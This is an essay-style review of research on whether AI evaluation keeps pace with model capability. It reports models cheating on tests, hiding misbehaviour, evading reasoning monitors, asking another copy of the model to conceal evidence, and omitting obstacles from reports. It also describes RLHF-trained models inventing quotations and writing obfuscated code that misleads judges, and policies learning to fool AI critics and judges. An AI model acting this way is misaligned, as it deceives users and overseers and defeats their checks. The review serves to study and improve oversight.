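The models' written reasoning was not enough to detect cheating either, because they often cheated without mentioning it there. In some cases they considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. In 2025, by contrast, METR had found o3's reasoning about cheating easy to recognise. METR used a classifier to search 2,752 of its past queries, and the examples it flagged did contain such reasoning. These findings don't establish that reasoning has become less revealing, because they concern different models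 and METR mostly read the examples that its classifier had scored highest.

### Falling rates and missed cheating

Some newer results point to less cheating in a more capable model. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports OpenAI's own test of whether a model goes beyond its assigned scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48.2% of cases without its production safeguards, and the more capable GPT-6 Astra in 0.0%. OpenAI built the test after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, so it had a strong reason to correct this behaviour. A rate of zero on its own test is weaker evidence than a similar result from an outside body on unfamiliar tasks.

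Detected cheating can also fall because detection has become worse. Suppose an old model and a new one both cheat on 10% of runs, and reviewers catch 90% of the old model's cheating but only 60% of the new model's. The reported rates are 9% and 6%, which looks like progress. But undetected cheating, which still inflates the score, has grown from 1% of runs to 4%.

Reviewers miss some cases of cheating. In 2025, METR compared two ways of detecting it in RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Inspecting unusually high scores revealed three cases and a monitoring model revealed four, with two cases in common. The first method therefore missed two of the five known cases and the second missed one, and both may have missed others. METR warned that its rates could be significant underestimates, and AISI describes its own as lower bounds. Neither organisation knows how far its figures fall below the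 true rate, or whether the shortfall is the same for every model.

METR finds Sol's fairly open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. METR says it could become more concerned if future models showed much less of it, since they might have learned to avoid detection. This worry is reasonable, but it means that a fall in detected cheating could reflect either less cheating or better concealment. To tell which, evaluators would need to estimate how much they miss, for example by planting known cases of cheating among the runs they review.

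The evaluations from November 2026 don't resolve this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest capability update, reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. The newer model was also better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. A low cheating rate for such a model would be weaker evidence of how it behaves outside tests than the same rate for o3.

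### Misleading a scorer and misleading a user

METR and AISI measured cheating against automatic scoring, not whether a user would have accepted the work. In 2025, automatic scores and what a user would have accepted often differed widely. METR found that o3 described its strategies openly and that the resulting programs usually failed in ways a person could notice at a glance or by trying them out, so a program could have received a perfect score from a test harness even though its user saw at once that it didn't work.

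Concealment would bring the two closer together, and later models show signs of it. METR noted that Sol sometimes hid its misbehaviour, and the incidents OpenAI shared included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. These are individual incidents, and the post gives no rate to compare with earlier models. Omissions from a model's account of its work affect users more directly. On most of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that both were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

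## Whether human judges are fooled more often after training

METR and AISI compared automatic scores with careful review, so their results don't show how often an ordinary judge would accept a bad answer. Wen and colleagues (ICLR 2025) tested this by paying people to judge a model's work before and after RLHF and checking every verdict against a known answer.

### The evaluators and their tasks

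For programming, Wen and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-Coder to pass the two simplest tests for each problem. The test results were a fair stand-in for human judgment, since they correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as strongly as two evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used Llama 2, also with 7 billion parameters, and questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens (a little under 4,000 words). Each question had two possible answers, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. The model chose an answer and wrote an argument for it. They trained it in two separate runs, one using a reward model trained on 8,525 human judgments of answers to such questions, and the other using a reward model trained on 38,716 general comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

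Thirty-five freelancers judged answers to the reading questions, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes per program. They were better than a random sample, because the team had dropped 10 candidates from each group after a trial round. Judges earned more money for correct verdicts. Reading judges could consult the passage, and programming judges could write and run their own tests. No judge knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

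| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False approval rate, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed in any of the three settings, so the gap between approval and correctness grew by nearly as much as approval did. After training with the task-specific reward model, judges were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

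The first two rows also show which kind of mistake became more common, because wrongful approvals raise the approval rate and wrongful rejections lower it, while both raise the error rate. If correctness stayed exactly level, wrongful approvals in programming rose by about 14 points, as a share of all programs, and wrongful rejections hardly changed. With the general reward model, wrongful approvals rose by about 8 points and wrongful rejections fell by about 1. With the task-specific reward model, wrongful approvals rose by about 11 points and wrongful rejections by about 5, so those judges also became worse at recognising right answers.

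Between 71% and 90% of judges made more mistakes on the trained model's answers, depending on the setting, so the results don't come from a few gullible judges. The increase in mistakes was statistically significant in all three settings, though only just in programming (p = 0.049), where ten people took part. Judges also put no less effort into checking the trained model's answers. They used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

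### How wrong answers became more convincing

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the untrained one often invented irrelevant evidence or switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model kept to one side and made up more plausible support. For a question about open-access journals, it invented quotations with figures in the billions of dollars, and the judge accepted the wrong answer because of the "statement and statistics".

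Wrong programs from the untrained model usually failed the first test a judge wrote. After training, some wrong programs passed all three to five tests the judge wrote, which the model had never seen. These programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges found them harder to read and relied more on testing. In one case, the judge found the mistake in the untrained model's program, which passed 58.3% of the full test suite, but was misled by the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8%.

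To test whether the flawed reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with the true reward, given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. This time correctness improved, and false approvals rose much less. The reading result is harder to interpret because this reward did nothing to improve the arguments, and judges often found them unconvincing and chose "not sure", which counted as a rejection.

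A classifier that used the models' internal activity to find errors did little better than guessing in this experiment. The same kind of classifier had been almost perfect at spotting bad programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them.

### Passages that the model could not read

In an ICLR 2026 blog post, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll reran the reading experiment from this work with the general reward model. As in the original, reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. Before training, the model had already chosen B for 88.5% of questions.

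The cause they found was in the training code, which cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of its average length. GPT-4o judged the remaining text insufficient to answer 86 to 88% of the questions. The reward model was given only the question, the two answers and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the passage. Under these conditions, a policy gains the most reward by guessing an answer and defending it well.

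Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then gave the whole passage to both the policy and the reward model. This required a model that could take in longer texts, so they replaced Llama 2 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They also asked the model to reason before answering instead of afterwards, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training, and the reward also rose. (Their appendix gives 36% and 70% for the training curve, without explaining the lower start.) In a further run, they kept the new model and instructions but withheld the text again.

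| | Text cut or withheld | Full passage for both |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, answer first | Reward rose, accuracy fell slightly | Not run |
| Llama 3.1, reasoning first | Accuracy stayed near chance, no hacking | Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% |

The re-examination attributes the original hacking entirely to the missing text. Its own results don't fully support this, because the hacking also disappeared when the text was still missing and only the model and instructions had changed. The full passage clearly explains the gain in accuracy, but either the passage or the new model and instructions might have been enough to stop the hacking.

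Chandna, Fluri and Carroll counted a run as hacking only if the reward rose while accuracy fell. That definition excludes runs where the reward rises while accuracy stays near chance, even though the gap still widens. Wen and colleagues reported something close to this for their human judges.

The re-examination covers one of the three original settings and includes no new human judges, so nobody knows how convincing the retrained model's wrong answers are. Because the model is 72% accurate, judges' approval rate can exceed its accuracy by at most 28 points, but they might still approve a larger share of its wrong answers than they did before training.

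The criticism is also weaker for programming. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that judges found hard to read. But the critics did not rerun this setting, and said they would be somewhat surprised if the truncation accounted for most of the effect. The rise in false approvals from 29.6% to 47.9% is therefore the most reliable of the three results.

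### The original team's reply

The original team replied in the first version of the critique that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They wanted to see whether a model trained under flawed supervision would mislead people, and they neither told it to deceive anyone nor trained it on examples of deception. They argued that an exploitable reward doesn't make the resulting behaviour intentional, since human preference data can be exploited too.

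They also defended the setup as realistic. Withholding the passage from the reward model, they argued, imitates a person who has only a few minutes and can't check every answer against a long passage. They added that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this, even if the largest laboratories have enough.

The first part of the reply is fair, because the training was not designed to produce deception. The comparison with a hurried person is only partly convincing. At an ordinary reading speed, a judge gets through perhaps 750 words in three minutes, about a fifth of a passage. But the judge can use that time to look up a quotation, which the reward model could not do. The comparison also doesn't explain why the policy should be unable to read the text it is answering questions about.

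The original paper also says that the behaviour emerged from standard, innocuous practices, unlike in earlier experiments whose rewards researchers had designed to be hacked, but it doesn't mention that the reward model lacked the passage. The reply instead calls the work a model organism, meaning a system that researchers build with a problem in order to study it. Under that description, the experiment is useful evidence, but it reveals little about how often the problem arises in a well-run training pipeline. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll don't dispute that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they think the reported effects are probably much too large.

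### Training, information and capability

Neither experiment isolates the effect of capability. Wen and colleagues compared each model with itself before and after training, so their results concern optimization pressure at a single model size. The results do not show whether a 70-billion-parameter model would have fooled the same judges more or less often.

The rerun used a stronger model but also changed the information available to it. The closest thing to a comparison of capability is the left-hand column of the table, where neither model had the text, and Llama 2 hacked but Llama 3.1 did not. The stronger model may therefore have been less prone to hacking. However, Llama 3.1 also had new instructions and different training settings, and the experiment measured only its reward and accuracy, without human judges.

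Completing the table would not have been simple. The average passage is longer than the 4,096 tokens Llama 2 can take in. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll could have given the model far more than 482 tokens, but they say their computing budget limited them to one run at a time, each lasting about three days.

The two experiments do fit the idea that a model exploits its evaluator when honest work is too hard. When most of the passage was missing, the model had no way to work out the right answer, so it could earn more reward only through persuasion. When the passage was available, training improved the answers. Judges may therefore be most at risk on tasks the model can't do, whatever the reason. Llama 2 couldn't do the task because text was missing, and a more capable model would have lacked that text too.

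### Larger models and persuasion

Some large experiments with people vary model size while holding training fixed, but they measure persuasion instead of how well people detect errors. In the largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed politics with a chatbot that was told to persuade them of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position before and after on a 100-point scale. The researchers trained open models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters for conversation in the same way, using the same 100,000 dialogues.

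Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for pretraining made these models 1.8 points more persuasive. The larger models' claims were also accurate more often. Commercial models, which their developers had trained in different ways, showed no reliable trend with size (0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9).

Post-training mattered more than model size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the two were thought to be the same size. The March version's share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. In one experiment, the share of inaccurate claims was about 13 points higher for GPT-4.5 than for GPT-3.5, a much smaller model.

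The team also optimized directly for persuasion. They trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change opinions, had two Llama models write 12 candidate replies at every turn, and sent the one it scored highest. This raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Choosing the best of 12 is light optimization, about 1.6 nats of KL divergence per reply. With training held fixed, larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate, whereas selecting replies for persuasion reduced accuracy.

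Persuasion was correlated with the number of checkable claims in a conversation, whether or not they were true. The inaccuracy of the claims doesn't seem to have persuaded people. When told to make up information, the largest Llama model made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human persuaders. In the study, 6,923 people chatted by text with either a model or a person, without being told which. The models moved opinions on British policy questions by 8.2 points more than ordinary participants did, and by 4.1 points more than elite debaters did after about eight hours with a coaching tool. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and the tool let them chat with the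 AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. In a separate test with real money, the model's effect on donations to Save the Children was more than three times that of professional fundraisers.

Speed and volume explain much of the lead. The models wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Without those limits, a listener in a typical 14-minute conversation would have to check a claim every 23 seconds to check them all.

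Listeners were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. However, unlike the judges in Wen and colleagues' study, these listeners were not asked to look for errors or paid to find them.

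Five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading matters less for ratings, because people usually rate an answer right away, when the effect is strongest.

### From persuasion to a wider gap

A gain in persuasion doesn't show that the gap between rated and actual helpfulness has widened. The participants discussed policies that have no correct answer to compare their opinions with, and the models had instructions to argue for one side. An assistant that answers a factual question may be just as persuasive when it is right as when it is wrong.

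The effect of persuasion also depends on how often the model is wrong and how strict its judges are. Suppose judges approve 40% of wrong answers and 80% of right ones, and a more persuasive style raises both rates by 10 points.

| | Model right on 40% of questions | Model right on 90% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, before and after | 56% → 66% | 76% → 86% |
| Approval minus correctness | 16 → 26 points | −14 → −4 points |
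| Wrong verdicts | 32% → 34% | 22% → 14% |

Persuasion makes judges overrate the weaker model even more. Judges are too strict with the stronger model, and persuasion corrects some of this, so they make fewer mistakes overall. But the false approval rate rises from 40% to 50% for both models.

Persuasion does more damage when it helps wrong answers more than right ones. This happened in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, where judges' wrongful approvals rose by about 14 points and their wrongful rejections hardly fell. The 2026 persuasion data seem closer to the even-handed case in the table, because accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. In that case, a more persuasive model would leave judges no better at telling its good answers from its bad ones, and the size of the gap would depend mostly on how many bad answers it gave.

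## Whether stronger AI makes evaluators more accurate

The judges in Wen and colleagues' experiment had no AI help. If a second model had checked the answers for mistakes, the judges might have approved fewer wrong ones, and a more capable model might have caught more mistakes. If so, evaluators could become more accurate as the models they rate become more capable, and the gap between rated and actual helpfulness could stay the same or shrink.

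Giving evaluators AI help works only if that help improves at least as fast as models' ability to mislead them. Suppose users bring harder tasks as models improve, so every model gets 40% of its answers wrong. Suppose also that evaluators always reject 10% of the right answers.

| | Wrong answers approved | Approval minus correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, reviewer alone | 30% | 6 points |
| New model, reviewer alone | 50% | 14 points |
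| New model, helper exposes 20% of the errors the reviewer would miss | 40% | 10 points |
| New model, helper exposes 40% of them | 30% | 6 points |
| New model, helper exposes 60% of them | 20% | 2 points |

The helper has to expose 40% of the errors that reviewers miss just to keep the gap from widening. False alarms from the helper could also shrink the gap without making reviewers more accurate, because wrongful rejections offset wrongful approvals.

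### Model-written critiques

The simplest kind of help is a critique, in which a model lists an answer's flaws for the reviewer. This can help even if the reviewer could not have found the flaws alone, because confirming a specific flaw is usually easier than finding one.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained OpenAI language models to summarize one aspect of a text and to criticize such summaries. They asked people to list every flaw they could find in a summary, either alone or with a set of model-written critiques. Some summaries contained a flaw that its writer had planted and recorded. People found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% with the critiques.

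Reviewers might accept false criticisms as well as true ones, so the people who had planted the flaws checked the reviewers' lists. They judged 71% of the criticisms valid with assistance and 73% without it, while the number of valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. Reviewers also rated the model's own summaries lower with the critiques, at an average of 4.9 out of 7 compared with 5.6 when working alone, which would reduce any overrating. But even with help, they missed more than half of the planted flaws.

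Saunders and colleagues also tested whether models' critiques improve as fast as their answers. They had five models of increasing capability criticize their own summaries. People found nothing to criticize in fewer than 15% of the weakest model's summaries but in more than 30% of the strongest model's. The stronger models still wrote helpful critiques of their own flawed summaries more often, so their ability to criticize grew faster than their ability to write summaries that were hard to criticize.

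The optimistic argument needs this trend to hold, but Saunders and colleagues had "no strong reason" to think it was fundamental. It was less consistent on artificial tasks such as adding numbers and alphabetizing words. The models had learned from human examples, and the team didn't know whether the trend would hold if both the answers and the critiques were trained with reinforcement learning. They also found that models could often recognize a flawed answer without explaining what was wrong with it. This gap didn't clearly shrink in larger models, so a stronger model may still detect flaws that its critiques don't mention.

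### Bugs found and bugs invented

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to code that ChatGPT had written for users. They used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs, so that the bugs' locations were known, and to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the programs, spending about 50 minutes on each review.

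Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred the models' critiques to human critiques in 63% of cases. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they didn't know some of the software libraries involved.

The models also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. A longer list of criticisms catches more real bugs but contains more false ones, so a developer has to choose how long it should be. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's list were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone and raised fewer false alarms, though still more than contractors working without help. Nobody knows which balance of real and false bugs gives the best training data, because finding out would require a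 separate training run for each.

Larger critic models missed fewer of the bugs inserted into code. By a rough extrapolation, ordinary ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much computing power in pretraining to match a version of CriticGPT trained to write critiques. An evaluator's tools can therefore improve through training for the task or through a more capable underlying model, and task training and underlying models can advance at different speeds.

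CriticGPT also seemed useful outside programming. The team ran it on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it raised a problem, a person checked the answer with the help of the critique, and in 24% of these cases they substantially lowered the rating because of the problem. Without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's usefulness, because the 24% covers only answers that it criticized. A convincing but mistaken critique could also have swayed the reviewers.

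A more recent test suggests that criticizing may be so much easier than answering that even weak models can do it. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) covers eight models and uses the stronger GPT-5.4 to judge their answers and critiques. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly, but GPT-5.4 agreed with 95.3% of its critiques. Across the eight models, the share of correct answers ranged from 16% to 99%, while agreement with critiques ranged only from 88% to 96%.

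If that result holds generally, an evaluator could stay useful while falling far behind the policy. But agreement with GPT-5.4 doesn't guarantee accuracy, since both models can make the same mistake. The narrow range also means this test offers little evidence that help improves with capability.

### How debate works

A single critic can mislead a reviewer too. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to let a second model answer back. A typical version works like this:

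1. The researchers take a question with two possible answers and give one answer to each of two copies of a model.
2. Both copies write an opening argument without seeing the other's.
3. Each copy reads the other's argument and replies, for a fixed number of rounds.
4. A weaker judge, either a person or a model, reads the exchange and chooses an answer.
5. The researchers repeat the debate with the positions swapped, so that a judge's preference for one speaker cancels out.

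If training rewards the winner of a debate, both sides become more persuasive together. Proponents hope that a lie is harder to defend than to refute, which would give the side with the right answer an advantage. Debate matters for the gap because the same model produces the answers and helps evaluators judge them, so the help should improve at the same rate as the answers.

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues unopposed for an answer that may be wrong. Consultancy resembles ordinary RLHF, where the reviewer sees only the arguments of the model that wrote the answer.

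Much of the early support for debate came from reading tasks like the one Wen and colleagues used. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters could quote from a story that the judge had not read. Debate made the judges more accurate, and their accuracy rose as the debaters became more persuasive. In the political conversations in the previous section, selecting replies for persuasion made claims less accurate. The results differ because each debater faced an equally persuasive opponent who could contest their claims.

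The main objection is that these judges couldn't see the passage, so the debaters may have helped mostly by finding the right quotations. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that the advantage weakened when judges could see it. They also discuss *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a 2024 study from Google DeepMind that tested debate on mathematics, programming and logic, where there was no hidden text. Debate's gains over consultancy were smaller on these tasks, and it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

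### People as judges of debates

Newer studies have tested people on claims they can't easily check, without giving the debaters a hidden text. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who already held views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, and consultancy lowered it by 1.3%.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgments about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with three turns of up to 100 words each.

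| What the judges saw | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gain from debate was statistically significant, but some of it could be because the group happened to start below 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two answers. Those percentages imply 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards, and 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing. A separate group that read debates before discussing them went from 52% to 63%, which makes a real benefit more likely, although that rise was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The two voting rows regroup judges from these same groups, so they are not independent confirmation.

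AI help might also make judges more confident without making them more accurate. Carro and colleagues found that 61% of judges who read debates were right, compared with 75% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. A developer could therefore improve accuracy by keeping only the confident verdicts, but this would discard nearly three quarters of all verdicts. Treating these judges' confidence ratings as probabilities would still overstate their accuracy.

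### When a critic helps a weaker AI judge

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps an AI judge. A stronger model answered a programming problem or a visual puzzle from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, and a second copy of the model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the answer. A weaker judge then read the exchange and decided whether the answer was right. Unlike the debaters in the early studies, neither copy had to defend an assigned position.

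The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, which averages performance on right and wrong answers so that judges can't do well by approving everything. They also examined how often judges who reached the correct verdict had checked the answer themselves instead of summarizing what the debaters wrote. The table compares debate with consultancy for each pair of models.

| Answering model and critic | Judge | Change in judge's score with a critic | Correct verdicts with checking, without and with a critic |
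|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +7.3 to +14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairs where debate helped, the false approval rate fell by 7 to 10 points and wrongful rejections hardly changed. The critic in those pairs was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges often repeated the debate's arguments instead of checking them.

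A critic's value depends on how much more it can tell about the answer than the judge can, and on whether the judge uses that information. The successful pairs were also the most capable, which fits the idea that critics help more as models become more capable, but five pairs are too few to show a trend. Both pairs tested on ARC-AGI-2 succeeded, and those puzzles were much harder than the programming problems, so the type of task may also explain part of the difference.

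One critique gave nearly all the benefit. Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference to the judges' verdicts, so this kind of help takes less effort than a full debate. However, Elasky and colleagues chose tasks with exact answers so that they could measure the judges' errors, and they consider it a hypothesis that the results extend to research plans or creative writing.

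### Training against a judge with help

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested at Google DeepMind whether a critic keeps a judge reliable while a policy trains against that judge, and reported the work in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The policy, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, solved competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which didn't change during training and never saw the right answers. It voted eight times on each solution, and the reward was the share of favourable votes.

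In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, the same policy also wrote a critique of each solution, and the critic's reward was the share of votes that the solution lost. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy, except in a third run, which used them directly for training.

| Reward | Peak accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|
| Judge sees the solution alone | 72.6% |
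| Judge also sees a critique | 74.7% |
| Right answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on correct answers. In the baseline, reward kept rising after accuracy peaked, while accuracy and the judge's reliability fell. With debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. This difference after the peak matters more than the 45%, because a developer without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

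The baseline policy learned to write comments made to look like the judge's own, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. Over the full run, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

The critic also learned to mislead the judge. In early trials without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues think this is probably the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players. Limiting critiques to lengths of up to 150 words prevented this, but it also stops a critic from fully explaining a subtle error.

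The team then weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The weaker judge became unreliable sooner, but letting the policy answer the critique made it more reliable again. With that extra round, the policy was nearly as accurate as with the stronger judge and a single critique. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from extra rounds, but they measured verdicts on fixed answers. Kenton and colleagues also found no benefit with their stronger judge.

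The weakened judge became more accurate even though the arguments were poor. Critics routinely invented quotations, and the policy replied in capital letters and accused the critic of errors.

In preliminary trials with a fixed critic, debate did no better than the baseline, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the policy. If that is right, a company that trains several generations of policies against the same good critic may lose most of the benefit.

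Mathematics is a favourable case because a judge can follow the steps and a critic can point to a wrong one. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a plausible argument may be much harder to tell from a sound one in subjective tasks. They chose mathematics because the known answers let them see when the judge was fooled.

### AI models as judges

Developers can also use a stronger model as the judge. Gabor and colleagues compared how well seven models could spot reward hacking in programs written by Codex and Claude Code, using human reviewers' labels as the correct answers. They separated the ordinary problems from the nine ambiguous ones.

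| Judge | Hacks missed, ordinary problems | False alarms, ordinary problems | Hacks missed, ambiguous problems | False alarms, ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

On ordinary problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo was clearly worse than the newer models, three of which missed no hacks. But Gabor and colleagues count only 12 hacks among 308 submissions, and their published rates imply that four of these were on ordinary problems, three by Claude Code and one by Codex. GPT-3.5 Turbo therefore seems to have missed all four. A judge that catches half of such hacks would still have about a 6% chance of catching all four, so the table has too few hacks to rank the newer models. On the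 ambiguous problems, GPT-5 missed as many hacks as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The test may also make the judges look better than they are. People reviewed mainly the submissions that an AI judge or an automatic check had flagged, so a hack that they all missed would not be among the 12. Contest programs are also short, and Gabor and colleagues note that Zhong and colleagues' AI judges did substantially worse on SWE-bench, where the code is longer and the goal less clear.

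Evidence on other tasks doesn't show a consistent advantage for AI judges. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. But Carro and colleagues found that debate helped some AI judges and hurt others.

| AI judge | Right before the debate | Right after |
|---|---|---|
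| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Most of the models could already answer the questions correctly, so debate had little room to improve their accuracy, while false arguments could reduce it. The smallest model's accuracy ended up close to chance. This is a concern for developers who want a small, cheap judge, because a judge that can't assess the arguments may be more accurate without them.

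### Mistakes that models share

A second model is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a judge and a critic each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, 4% of errors escape both. If they miss the same errors, 20% escape and the critic adds nothing. Two more capable models that each miss 10% would still let through 10% if they missed the same errors, which is worse than the weaker pair with unrelated misses.

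Whether AI help for evaluators keeps pace with policies therefore depends partly on whether models make more similar errors as they become more capable. Developers train many models on similar text, and often use one model's outputs or judgments to train another. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy trained on an AI judge's ratings inherits that judge's blind spots and can learn to exploit them.

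Several results show that shared errors make evaluation less accurate. When the critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiment were wrong, they had usually endorsed a bad answer rather than invented an objection to a good one, so they tended to err in the same direction as an overgenerous judge. On ARC-AGI-2, judges erred mostly by adopting the answering model's view of the puzzle. Replacing the critic with a second copy that only defended its own answer worked less well than debate because it added advocacy without an independent check.

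Carro and colleagues tested the effect of variety among judges more directly by letting panels of AI judges discuss their verdicts after a debate. When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a question, their accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. When the seven judges came from a mix of models by three developers, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the mix of models may not explain the whole improvement. Adding more judges without adding variety didn't help, and panels of three did about as well as panels of seven.

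None of these experiments compares the overlap in errors between weaker and stronger models. But they show that a model's accuracy alone doesn't reliably predict how well it will check another model, and that using copies of the policy as its critic and judge carries a particular risk.

### The distance between overseer and overseen

Even good help may fail if the policy is too far ahead of the evaluator. In *Scaling laws for scalable oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues had weaker models try to oversee stronger ones in four games: debate, the deception game Mafia, a search for a backdoor hidden in code, and a war game. They measured the difference in strength in Elo points. According to Elasky and colleagues, oversight succeeded most often in debate at a given difference, but its success rate fell in every game as the overseen model grew stronger.

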